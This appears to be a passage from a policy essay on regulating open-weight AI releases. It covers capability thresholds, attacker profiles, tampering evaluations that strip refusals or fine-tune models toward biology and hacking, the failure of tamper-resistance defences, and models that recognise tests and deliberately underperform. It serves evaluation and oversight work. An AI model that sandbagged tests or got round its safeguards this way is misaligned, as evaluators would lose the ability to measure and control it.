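| Training compute | Before training | Predictable, and spares most developers | Efficient training, distillation, cheap post-training, heavy use of inference compute |
| Screening test | Once the model runs | Measures dangerous ability | Fields outside the test, and abilities that a poor set-up hides |
| Closeness to the best closed model | After a comparison | Directs effort to the releases that change most | Dangerous models that trail a fast-moving frontier |
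| Developer size | From company accounts | Easy to verify | Small developers with strong models |

The triggers work better in sequence. A low compute threshold can exclude most models, a screen can identify which of the rest need a full evaluation, and closeness to the frontier can determine how thorough that evaluation should be.

### When an updated model needs a new test

GLM-5.3's cyber gains came from post-training on an unchanged base model, and such training can take little compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* observes that training a model to benefit from more inference compute may need very little data or computing power and still improve results a great deal. A rule that required retesting only after a large amount of extra training compute would miss this kind of update.

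Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, and the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability. The smaller model will seem harmless by its compute total unless the law also counts the compute used to train the larger one, which may belong to a competitor.

Better software around a model can also raise its results without any training at all, as it did in the Japanese test of GLM-5.3.

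Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected abilities after any material change to a model's training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and ability to act as an agent, or method of release. A change in the method of release includes making a previously hosted model available for download.

The word "material" would cause disputes, because developers adjust their models constantly. A drafter could instead require the screening test for every version a developer intends to publish, and a full evaluation whenever the score in any field exceeds that of the last fully evaluated version by more than the normal variation between runs. If each version were compared only with the one before it, a developer could add 30 points in ten updates of three points each without triggering a full evaluation.

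Requiring a retest should not imply that the developer has broken the rule. Raman and colleagues warn against rules that discourage developers from looking for small increases in capability, and would treat such an increase as a reason to test further. If every detectable increase counted as a breach, developers would have a motive to use tests that miss small ones.

### Sparing small models and academic work

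The simplest way to protect small developers is to exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, and to set that floor well below the figures in current laws. A floor of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would exempt a model with 7 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Most university projects would fall far below the floor. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to take the screening test.

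Some small models are dangerous because they are specialised. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues made simple changes to a model for discovering medicines. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A compute floor designed for general-purpose language models would not cover such a model. A drafter would need a separate trigger based on the model's purpose or its training data, such as data on toxins or dangerous viruses.

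Exempting universities as institutions would be a mistake, since a downloader gets the same weights whoever publishes them. It would be safer to exempt particular activities, such as training a model, studying it, and sharing it under controlled access with named colleagues. If a university wanted to publish a model above the floor, the authority could run the screening test at public expense.

The tests should also be no more burdensome than necessary. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies a principle from European law that requires an authority to choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. This is hard at present because researchers rarely report an evaluation's cost alongside its effectiveness, which makes tests difficult to compare.

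### Three kinds of threshold

An absolute threshold specifies a harmful task, such as taking over a simulated company network without human help, and the conditions under which a model must not be able to do it. Testers can test for this before release, and the result doesn't depend on what competitors have published. The main difficulty is that the task is only a stand-in for a real attack.

A relative threshold compares the model with an alternative, most often the open models already available. Testers can measure this too by running the same tests on both. But each release raises the baseline for the next, and Raman and colleagues reject comparison with earlier open models as a basis for publishing weights, calling it a "slippery slope". Their own threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a baseline without AI. A model crosses the threshold when it is substantially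 more useful for planning or carrying out an attack than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. This baseline changes slowly, although testers would now have to switch off the AI-written answers in search engines.

A harm-based threshold specifies deaths or financial damage, as several American bills do. It states most directly what the public wants to avoid, but nobody can measure the harm before release. Suppose experts think that between 10 and 1,000 people would try to use a model for an attack, and that each would have a 0.1% to 1% chance of succeeding because of the model. The expected number of additional attacks is then between 0.01 and 10. Two officials could both follow the rule and reach opposite decisions on that evidence. Raman and colleagues find the same problem in the wider literature on rare catastrophes, where estimates tend to give a broad range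 instead of a clear cutoff.

The legislature should still state in the statute the kind and scale of harm it wants to prevent, because that harm is the reason some tasks count and others don't. The authority can then choose measurable tasks as proxies for it.

DeepSeek's policy combines relative and absolute thresholds. Its levels are relative and determine how strict the process is, but the red line that decides the outcome for an L3 model is meant to be absolute. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and a still-developing international discussion. That fairly describes the state of the evidence, but it also means that a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model decides how wide the safety margin is.

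The rule must also specify how to treat an uncertain result. Raman and colleagues describe two options: require the average estimate to lie below the threshold, or require the upper end of the confidence interval to. The choice would decide the result in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues if the law prohibited a model that doubled novices' success on a typical laboratory task. The pooled estimate, a 1.4-fold increase, would pass, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62, would fail. Raman and colleagues would respond to such an overlap with a larger study. Requiring one is the more cautious course for open weights, but because a small trial can rule out very little, a harmless model might wait months for a larger one.

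### Naming the attacker

Whether a model can carry out an attack depends on how many attempts its user can afford, so "the model can carry out the attack" is not yet a usable threshold. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes five has a 10% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 100 has an 87% chance. UK AISI estimated that a long attack run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, a budget of $1,000 pays for 21 attempts and a budget of $50,000 pays for more than a thousand.

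Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers describe the attacker before they begin. The description covers six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five levels. Zhang gives two examples:

- A radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology works alone for one to six months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. This person already has the knowledge, so the test should measure whether the model helps with planning, and the participants should be trained biologists.
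- A criminal group of five has between $50,000 and $1 million, good technical skills and up to a week. Its members know little about their target, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up that research.

A test with undergraduates would reveal little about what a microbiologist could do with the model, however well the testers ran it. Zhang's survey of twelve developers' safety policies suggests that a mismatch between the people tested and the attacker of concern is hard to detect at present. Magic, an American company, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some described no attacker. Two companies can therefore report that a model is below the same threshold when they have tested for different attackers.

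The budget levels are based on past cases. One study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. A test that assumes a $50,000 budget would represent most plots, but not the ones that killed the most people or came closest to producing chemical weapons on an industrial scale. Legislators, not technical staff, have to decide which attackers the law is meant to stop.

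Zhang's taxonomy is a proposal from a master's project, and no regulator has shown that it improves evaluations. But a drafter can adopt the basic idea without the exact levels. Raman and colleagues say a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, and evaluators can't do that if each assumes a different attacker.

### Why an open release may need a lower threshold

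Tse and colleagues base their case for a lower open-weight threshold on four dimensions.

The *deployment environment* is where people use the model and under what controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, it will not know whether the model is running in a hospital, in a bank or on a criminal's rented server.

The *threat source* is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. An open release reaches all of them at once. They can also help one another. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model, so an ordinary user only has to download it.

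*Enabling capability* is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can test the system as customers will use it, but the relevant measure for an open-weight model is the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do by altering it.

*Societal resilience* is society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through good cyber defences or DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. The other three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates. As resilience improves, society can absorb more of that risk, so a model that is too dangerous this year could be acceptable in three years.

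Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts with a hosted model and its safeguards stop 90% of them, so the model helps with 100. If the same model were released openly without safeguards, it would help with all 1,000. To keep the expected number of successful attacks the same, each assisted attempt would have to be a tenth as likely to succeed. If a 1% success rate was tolerable for the hosted model, the limit for the open one would be 0.1%.

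If hosted safeguards stop a share *s* of attempts, removing them multiplies the number that get through by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). The factor is 2 if they stop half and 100 if they stop 99%. The case for a lower threshold for open models therefore depends on how well closed companies' safeguards work. If attackers can easily get around them, the two thresholds should be close together. An open release may also attract more attempts, because nobody can ban its users. With 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000, the factor in the example would be 20.

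Tse and colleagues give no numbers, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This suits a developer's internal policy better than a law, since two officials could weigh the same four dimensions and disagree. A law would need a fixed margin. Raman and colleagues suggest one for open weights, for example halfway between the level of a novice and that of a human expert. If novices scored 20 on a test and experts 60, the line would be at 40.

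Supporters of open weights object that this reasoning considers only attackers, when open models also help defenders and so make society more resilient. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, argues that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, points to Hugging Face's use of open models during the July intrusion. Tse and colleagues accept part of the objection and say safety work by the open community might allow thresholds to rise over time.

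In the example, the open release would be no worse than the hosted one only if the defenders' gains stopped 900 of the 1,000 attempts. That is a demanding condition, and defenders could have done some of the same work with the hosted model. But the calculation understates the benefit, because a repaired flaw also protects against attackers who use other models or none. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on whether defenders can act before attackers do, which differs greatly between computers and diseases.

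### Separate thresholds for cyber and biology

Software companies can often fix a flaw within days or weeks and send the update to millions of machines. Developing, producing and administering a vaccine takes much longer, and nobody can withdraw knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest drawing a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, where they would allow a more adaptive approach.

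The threshold for cyber capabilities could adapt as developers patch software. A model that can exploit a known browser flaw becomes less dangerous once most people have installed the patch, so the authority could test models against up-to-date software, and the threshold would rise as defences improve. But hospitals and factories may run outdated systems for years, and a model that can find new flaws and turn them into attacks remains dangerous after any particular flaw is patched. The threshold should therefore be based on general abilities, such as completing an attack on a defended network, and the authority should update that network regularly.

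Raman and colleagues' cyber threshold includes models that change attackers' methods faster than defences can develop, or that expose targets attackers previously left alone. This describes the danger well, but testers would need to turn it into tasks before they could apply it.

An early line is easier to justify for biology, but it is harder to decide where to set it. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests before the gpt-oss release in August 2025, the best models came within five percentage points of human experts on questions about practical laboratory work and troubleshooting. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model o3, and other leading open models did about as well. Unless novices also score close to experts on that test, a line halfway between novice and expert scores would have blocked the release of several open models more than a year ago.

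Stopping them would probably not have prevented much harm. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices with access to leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from the same period made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the core tasks. A threshold based on written answers alone would probably be too strict, but one that required proof of laboratory success would come too late for most releases.

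A reasonable compromise is to give the two kinds of evidence different consequences. A high score on a knowledge test could justify delaying the release while experts examine the steps at which novices usually fail, but not refusing it. The authority would also need separate thresholds for novices who want to produce a known agent and trained biologists who want to develop a new one, because a model may help only one of these groups.

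Either kind of capability threshold lets a developer comply by removing the dangerous ability. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. Such a model should pass if an attempt to restore the ability fails. A ban on models of a certain size would give developers no reason to remove dangerous abilities.

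### Who revises the thresholds

DeepSeek's ethics committee, which oversees its policy, has at least seven members, all from the company's management, legal, safety, policy and technical teams. Such a committee can react quickly, but nobody on it represents the people who would bear the harm. Raman and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't set risk tolerances alone, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

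China may end up with thresholds set by the state. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which developers freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in the country. The government could set the boundaries between tiers for reasons of industrial policy as well as safety.

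The statute should set how much risk the public accepts, and from which attackers, because that is a political choice. An authority that can consult biologists, security specialists, developers and the operators of vulnerable systems should decide which tests represent that risk and which scores count as too dangerous. The thresholds would soon be out of date if every change needed an act of Congress. But the authority should not be able to change everything, because a new government could then abolish the rule without a vote.

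Different parts of the rule need review at different intervals. At Z.ai's pace of releases, an authority that updated its screening tests once a year would miss several generations of models. Reviewing those tests every three months would be more realistic, because developers train on published tasks and models soon reach the maximum score. The authority could review the capability thresholds yearly, and again after a serious incident or a sudden jump in a closed model's abilities. It also needs to review the compute floor yearly and must be able to lower it as well as raise it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

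Tightening the threshold should require different evidence from loosening it. New test results, an attack in which a model played a part, or a trial showing that models help novices more than expected would justify a stricter threshold. To loosen it, the authority should have to show that the old test overstated the danger or that the danger has since fallen, for instance because operators have repaired the systems at risk or DNA suppliers now screen their orders. More models reaching the same level should not count as evidence for loosening, because the threshold would then rise with every release.

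The yearly review could include the periodic look at cumulative trends that Tse and colleagues call for. The authority could publish how the best open model in each field compares with the best one available on a fixed starting date, along with its reasons for keeping or changing each threshold. To give developers some stability, a threshold should normally stay the same for a model already under review, with an exception for new evidence of severe danger.

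## Testing the model as others could alter it

A capability threshold applies to the model that the testers measured, but an attacker may use an altered version. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, compress it, edit it or connect it to better tools. If officials test only the released version, they will learn little about the altered versions that should concern them most.

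### Why a test of the shipped model gives a lower bound

A capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what people could get a model to do. Others may get more out of it than the testers did by using better prompts, making more attempts or changing the weights.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models from August 2025, show how low that bound can be. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The shipped model scored about zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure how much it knew. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy beat human experts' score of about 20%.

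*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of open-source tools for comparing a model before and after somebody removes its safeguards, estimates dangerous capability as a product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous topics × share of harmful requests the model answers

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right but answers only 5% of harmful requests. Its effective capability is the product of the two, 3.5%. If an altered copy answers 95% of the requests, the figure rises to 66.5%, even though the copy is no more accurate. The difference between the two figures is the safety gap. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it widens as models get larger, which makes sense because a larger model can usually answer more questions correctly, so its refusals hide more capability.

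Alteration can also add abilities, so testers have to measure accuracy again after changing the model, which is the purpose of a tampering evaluation. Tse and colleagues, drawing on *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by Che and colleagues (2025), write that such tests give tighter upper bounds than tests that only send the model inputs and read its outputs. That is true for attackers weaker than the testers, such as people who only write prompts. An attacker with more money, better data or a newer method could still get more out of the model than the testers did.

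A pass also applies to only one version of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nobody has to evaluate derivative models before people use them, and that each generation of derivatives moves further from the version that was tested. Since testers can't examine all of these versions in advance, they can only choose a type of attacker to imitate, alter the model as that attacker could, and see how capable it becomes.

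### The attacker and the budget

A protocol should therefore begin with a threat model describing the attacker's skills, data, equipment and money. OpenAI assumed an expert attacker with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), who could collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. It also assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

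A budget of that size covers the criminal group with up to $1 million in Zhang's examples, but not a state or a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, describes another attacker outside the threat model. A biology start-up with more resources could retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. A law on open weights should account for this case, because attackers can use improvements that other people paid for.

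A protocol should specify the attacker's data and specialists' time as well as the computing budget. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions on computing, but its training data for the hacking tests consisted of only 264 practice challenges. The extra training produced little improvement, and Wallace and colleagues list the small, incomplete training sets among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. Z.ai's results with GLM-5.3 suggest that more varied tasks can help a great deal, although the two models differ too much for those results to show what better data would have done for gpt-oss.

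If the testers have less to spend than the attacker, they will underestimate the danger by an unknown amount. One remedy is to alter the model at several budgets, for example $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and report the score at each. If the score levels off, more money would probably add little, but if it is still rising at the largest budget, a richer attacker would probably get further. OpenAI saw both patterns as it trained gpt-oss further, with scores on many biology tests rising substantially and hacking scores hardly moving.

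### Alterations the test should cover

OpenAI trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general abilities. It also trained the model to be better at biology or hacking. A rule that required only the first kind of training would be cheaper to meet, but testing would then miss the skills that an attacker could add.

Tse and colleagues want testers to cover a wider range of changes, including compression, merging with other models, distillation into a smaller model and direct edits to the model's internal workings. Some of these changes are routine, and many people will only run a compressed copy. Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data. A protocol should include ordinary changes like these because they affect far more users than deliberate attacks do.

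The broadest comparison of alterations is *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. It scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller compliance and more specific, convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

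Hossain and colleagues counted an alteration only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some altered models answered every harmful request but had lost so much ability that their answers might have been useless. A regulator who measured only refusals would overstate the danger of such a model. The test should therefore report, for each altered copy, both how often it answers harmful requests and how capable it remains.

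The 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters, although Hossain and colleagues also ran tests on models with 32 and 70 billion. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion. Altering a model of that size takes much more hardware, which gives some protection against amateurs but not against a professional team. Resistance also varied between model families in ways that were hard to predict. Post-training appeared to make models more resistant in one family and less resistant in another, so an official can't assume that a result for one developer's model applies to another's.

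### Tools and test conditions

The protocol also has to specify what the model can use during the test. OpenAI gave its altered models a web browser and, for the hacking tests, a command line with security software installed. A browser makes the test more realistic but lets the model look up published solutions, so OpenAI blocked sites that carried them. OpenAI did not observe the models using the browser to cheat.

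In the hacking tests, the browser made little difference. The altered model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. In most failures, the model misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools incorrectly, or abandoned promising approaches too soon. These mistakes had little to do with knowledge of computer security.

An attacker could correct some of these faults by improving the software around the model, without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was simpler than some that other researchers had used successfully. The faulty first run of the Japanese test of GLM-5.3 shows how much the set-up can matter. A binding protocol should require the best publicly available software for each task. It should also require someone to read the logs, because a score of zero caused by a time limit does not measure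 what the model can do.

### Comparison models

OpenAI compared its altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High level. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It scored below the expert score of 54% at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

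The hacking results were weaker. The altered model may have improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints from OpenAI.

OpenAI did not alter the three competing open models, so its comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. That error was on the cautious side, but a developer could understate its model's danger by comparing the unaltered model with altered versions of older ones. The protocol should require testers to alter the new model and the strongest existing open model in the same way and with the same tools. An authority could keep results for a few reference models so that each developer doesn't have to alter and test them again.

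The comparison with o3 has a different problem. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 with its refusals removed to estimate what attackers could get from the public version by tricking it. If the public version's safeguards worked well, attackers could get less from it than OpenAI estimated, and gpt-oss added more danger than the comparison suggests. OpenAI therefore needed to judge absolute as well as marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend.

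### How many runs are enough

Models do not give the same answer every time, so a result always carries some chance error. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Anthropic reported in September. The difference between the two success rates is 1.5 percentage points. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *n* is the number of attempts per model, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

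1.96 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*)

The margin of error is about 4.6 points. Mythos Preview could be anywhere from three points worse than GLM-5.3 to six points better, so the test does not show which model is better or that they are equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points, testers would need about 8,200 attempts with each model.

This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but the benchmark has only 41 flaws, which implies ten attempts at each. A model that exploits a flaw once is likely to do so again. If results for the same flaw had a correlation of 0.5, the 410 attempts would contain about as much information as 75 independent ones. The margin of error for GLM-5.3's own 12% success rate would grow from about three points to seven. Adding new flaws would then reduce the margin more than repeating attempts at the old ones.

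A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. So a model with no successes in 100 runs could still have a true success rate of about 3%. The table applies this to an attacker who can make 50 attempts. The costs use UK AISI's estimate of $46 for a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2.

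| Test runs, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate | Cost of the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% | $1,380 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% | $4,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% | $13,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | $138,000 |

If open models face stricter thresholds than hosted ones, they also need more test runs. In the earlier example, the tolerable success rate was 1% for a hosted model and 0.1% for an open one, and showing that a model is below the lower limit takes ten times as many runs. For a leading developer, $138,000 is a small expense, but a university could not easily pay that much for each kind of attack.

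The protocol should base the number of attempts on the threat model, because the number that matters depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They considered this feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but likely to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

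Testers can also overestimate the danger by trying many alterations and reporting only the highest score. Suppose they make 40 altered copies, each with a true success rate of 10%, and run each one 100 times. The highest-scoring copy will probably score around 17% by luck alone. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the most dangerous copy on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. OpenAI did something similar when it used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop the hacking training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final measurement.

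### When the model recognises the test

Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model would succeed in 20% of real attacks, but recognises a test in 60% of test runs and deliberately fails those runs. Testers will measure a success rate of about 20% × (1 − 0.6) = 8%, however often they repeat the test.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined this ability in 15 open-weight models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts, one resembling normal use and the other hinting at a test. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two types of prompt using the model's internal activity. The signal separating them grew steadily with model size, following a curve that could be used to forecast the ability in larger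 models.

The finding does not show that these models deliberately did worse on tests, because a model can register the difference without acting on it. The forecast also requires a long extrapolation to reach current models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it suggests that the problem will be greatest for the models that most need testing.

Testers who have the weights can do more about hidden abilities than testers who only have an API. They can look for the same internal signal during a dangerous-capability test and compare runs where it is strong with runs where it is weak. They can also reward the model for succeeding at similar tasks, as OpenAI did, which should make it harder for the model to keep hiding an ability. Neither method is guaranteed to reveal every hidden ability. A protocol should at least require some tasks that closely resemble real use, and treat a large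 difference between results on realistic and artificial tasks as a reason to raise the estimate of the model's abilities.

### What the developer should report

A report has to let another expert judge whether the attack was strong enough and whether the result was below the threshold. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss meets the first requirement better than the second. METR made 17 recommendations for improving the tests, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. Those nine included making the training data more similar to the laboratory-procedure test and correcting that test, which had overestimated performance.

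OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for the High level, though METR had asked for them. This mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the rating could depend heavily on the fourth, which tested laboratory procedures. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High. Outsiders can check the scores, but without the thresholds they cannot check whether the scores support that conclusion.

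The terms of the review also limited it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the study. METR says its conclusions did not change, but a statute should not let the developer set such terms.

METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds before testing and keep them the same between releases. If a new benchmark makes this impractical, developers could show the updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before using them. A law could require this. The test report should also give the threat model, the budget, every alteration tried, the tools, the comparison models, the number of runs, the failures and the margins of error. Tse and colleagues would also have it state whether the model reasons at length before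 answering, and whether monitors read all of that reasoning or only the final output.

Some details would help attackers, so the public report should be less specific than the one the authority receives. OpenAI described its training only in general terms and did not release the altered weights.

Few developers have reported anything comparable. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They set four criteria for evaluations that suit the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes tests under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, and says it remains unclear how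 to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Thinking Machines ran a less demanding test than OpenAI's on altered copies of its Inkling models. The company's account gives no scores and describes no attempt to make the copies better at hacking or weapons work. The model card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. Such a list shows which risks a developer considered, but a regulator would also need to know whether anyone had altered the model before testing it.

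### Whether safeguards can survive alteration

A developer might reply that worst-case testing is unnecessary if the safeguards are hard to remove. Before 2025, researchers proposed many ways to make removal difficult. TAR, a well-known method from 2024, simulated attacks during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. Other methods tried to disrupt the internal processes behind harmful answers or to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

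These defences have performed poorly. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five copies of a Llama model with such defences, TAR among them. Each of the five failed against at least one kind of tampering. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that attackers could reverse such techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning methods have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

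Early tests were too easy, so defences looked much stronger than they were. Papers on new defences often reported that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attacked the defended models, the best withstood only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. The original papers also used different attacks and measures, so nobody could compare one defence with another.

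Qi and colleagues had warned about this in December 2024 in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their case studies showed that such tests can easily make safeguards seem more durable than they are. Tse and colleagues use this finding to argue for wider uncertainty in estimates of the remaining risk. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveyed 15 recent defences and found that developers were still largely testing them against fixed attacks. These attacks took no account of how the defence worked, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and change methods.

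A regulator should therefore count a safeguard only if a skilled team that knows how it works has tried and failed to remove it within the attacker's budget. Developers would still have a reason to build better safeguards, because one that raised the cost of removal from $100 to $100,000 would stop many people. That protection would end once a single group paid to remove the safeguard and published the altered model.

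Removing dangerous material from the training data has produced more promising results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on dangerous biological topics before training. Tse and colleagues count this among studies in which filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, without getting worse at unrelated tasks. An attacker cannot uncover knowledge that the model never learned. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, although it discarded many harmless documents.

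Filtering worked less well for OpenAI, which roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. How well filtering works may depend on how thorough it is. It also seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and it is unclear whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

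Even a thoroughly filtered model can use dangerous information that somebody supplies when asking a question. An attacker could give it documents or connect it to a search tool. A filtered model therefore needs to be tested both without the missing knowledge and with it. When the model is given documents, the fair comparison is with a person who has the same documents but no model, because an attacker who already has them gains only what the model adds. Testers should also check whether further training on the missing material restores the ability at a cost the attacker could afford.

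### How much margin to leave

In a tampering evaluation, testers modify the model themselves and measure the resulting gain. They can try only some of the modifications others could make later, so the margin has to cover the gain they could not measure.

The earlier example set the line at 40, halfway between novices and experts. An altered model might score 24 after $10,000 of further training and 29 after $100,000. If another tenfold increase in spending added another five points, an attacker who spent $1 million would raise the score to 34. Adding a four-point margin of error brings the estimate to 38, which leaves two points to cover better tools, new training methods and any ability the model concealed.

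That is too little, given how much post-training alone added to GLM-5.3 in about two months. An authority in this position should postpone the release and pay for the $1 million test to replace the extrapolation with a measurement. If the score levelled off at 30, the margin would be much more comfortable.

The margin also has to last, because the weights stay public while the cost of altering them falls. If that cost halved every year, an alteration that costs $1 million today would cost $125,000 in three years. Testers should therefore imitate a richer attacker than the one the law is meant to stop today. With costs halving every year, a budget ten times that attacker's would be enough for a little over three years.

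Too wide a margin would block useful models that pose little danger, so developers should be able to reduce it with better evidence. More runs reduce statistical error, larger budgets reduce the need to extrapolate, and realistic tasks make concealment less likely. No amount of testing will remove the allowance for methods that nobody has invented yet. That allowance should be larger for biology than for hacking, because defenders can repair some of the damage from hacking after a mistaken release.

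## The review: who tests, how long it takes and who decides

Testers need a model's weights before release if they are to alter the model before the public does. A binding review therefore has to begin some weeks before the developer plans to publish, and the law has to specify who receives the weights, how long they may test and what happens if they don't finish in that time.

### From notice to decision

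The developer opens the review by notifying the authority that it intends to publish a model's weights. The notice should give the planned release date, the training compute, the licence, the developer's own test results and every version it plans to publish, including compressed ones. The developer then hands over the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The authority can later use the hash to check that the published model is the one it tested.

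The review's time limit should start only when the authority has both the weights and the documents, because otherwise a developer could use it up by answering slowly. The authority should have about three working days to say what is missing, so that it can't postpone the start by asking for one more document.

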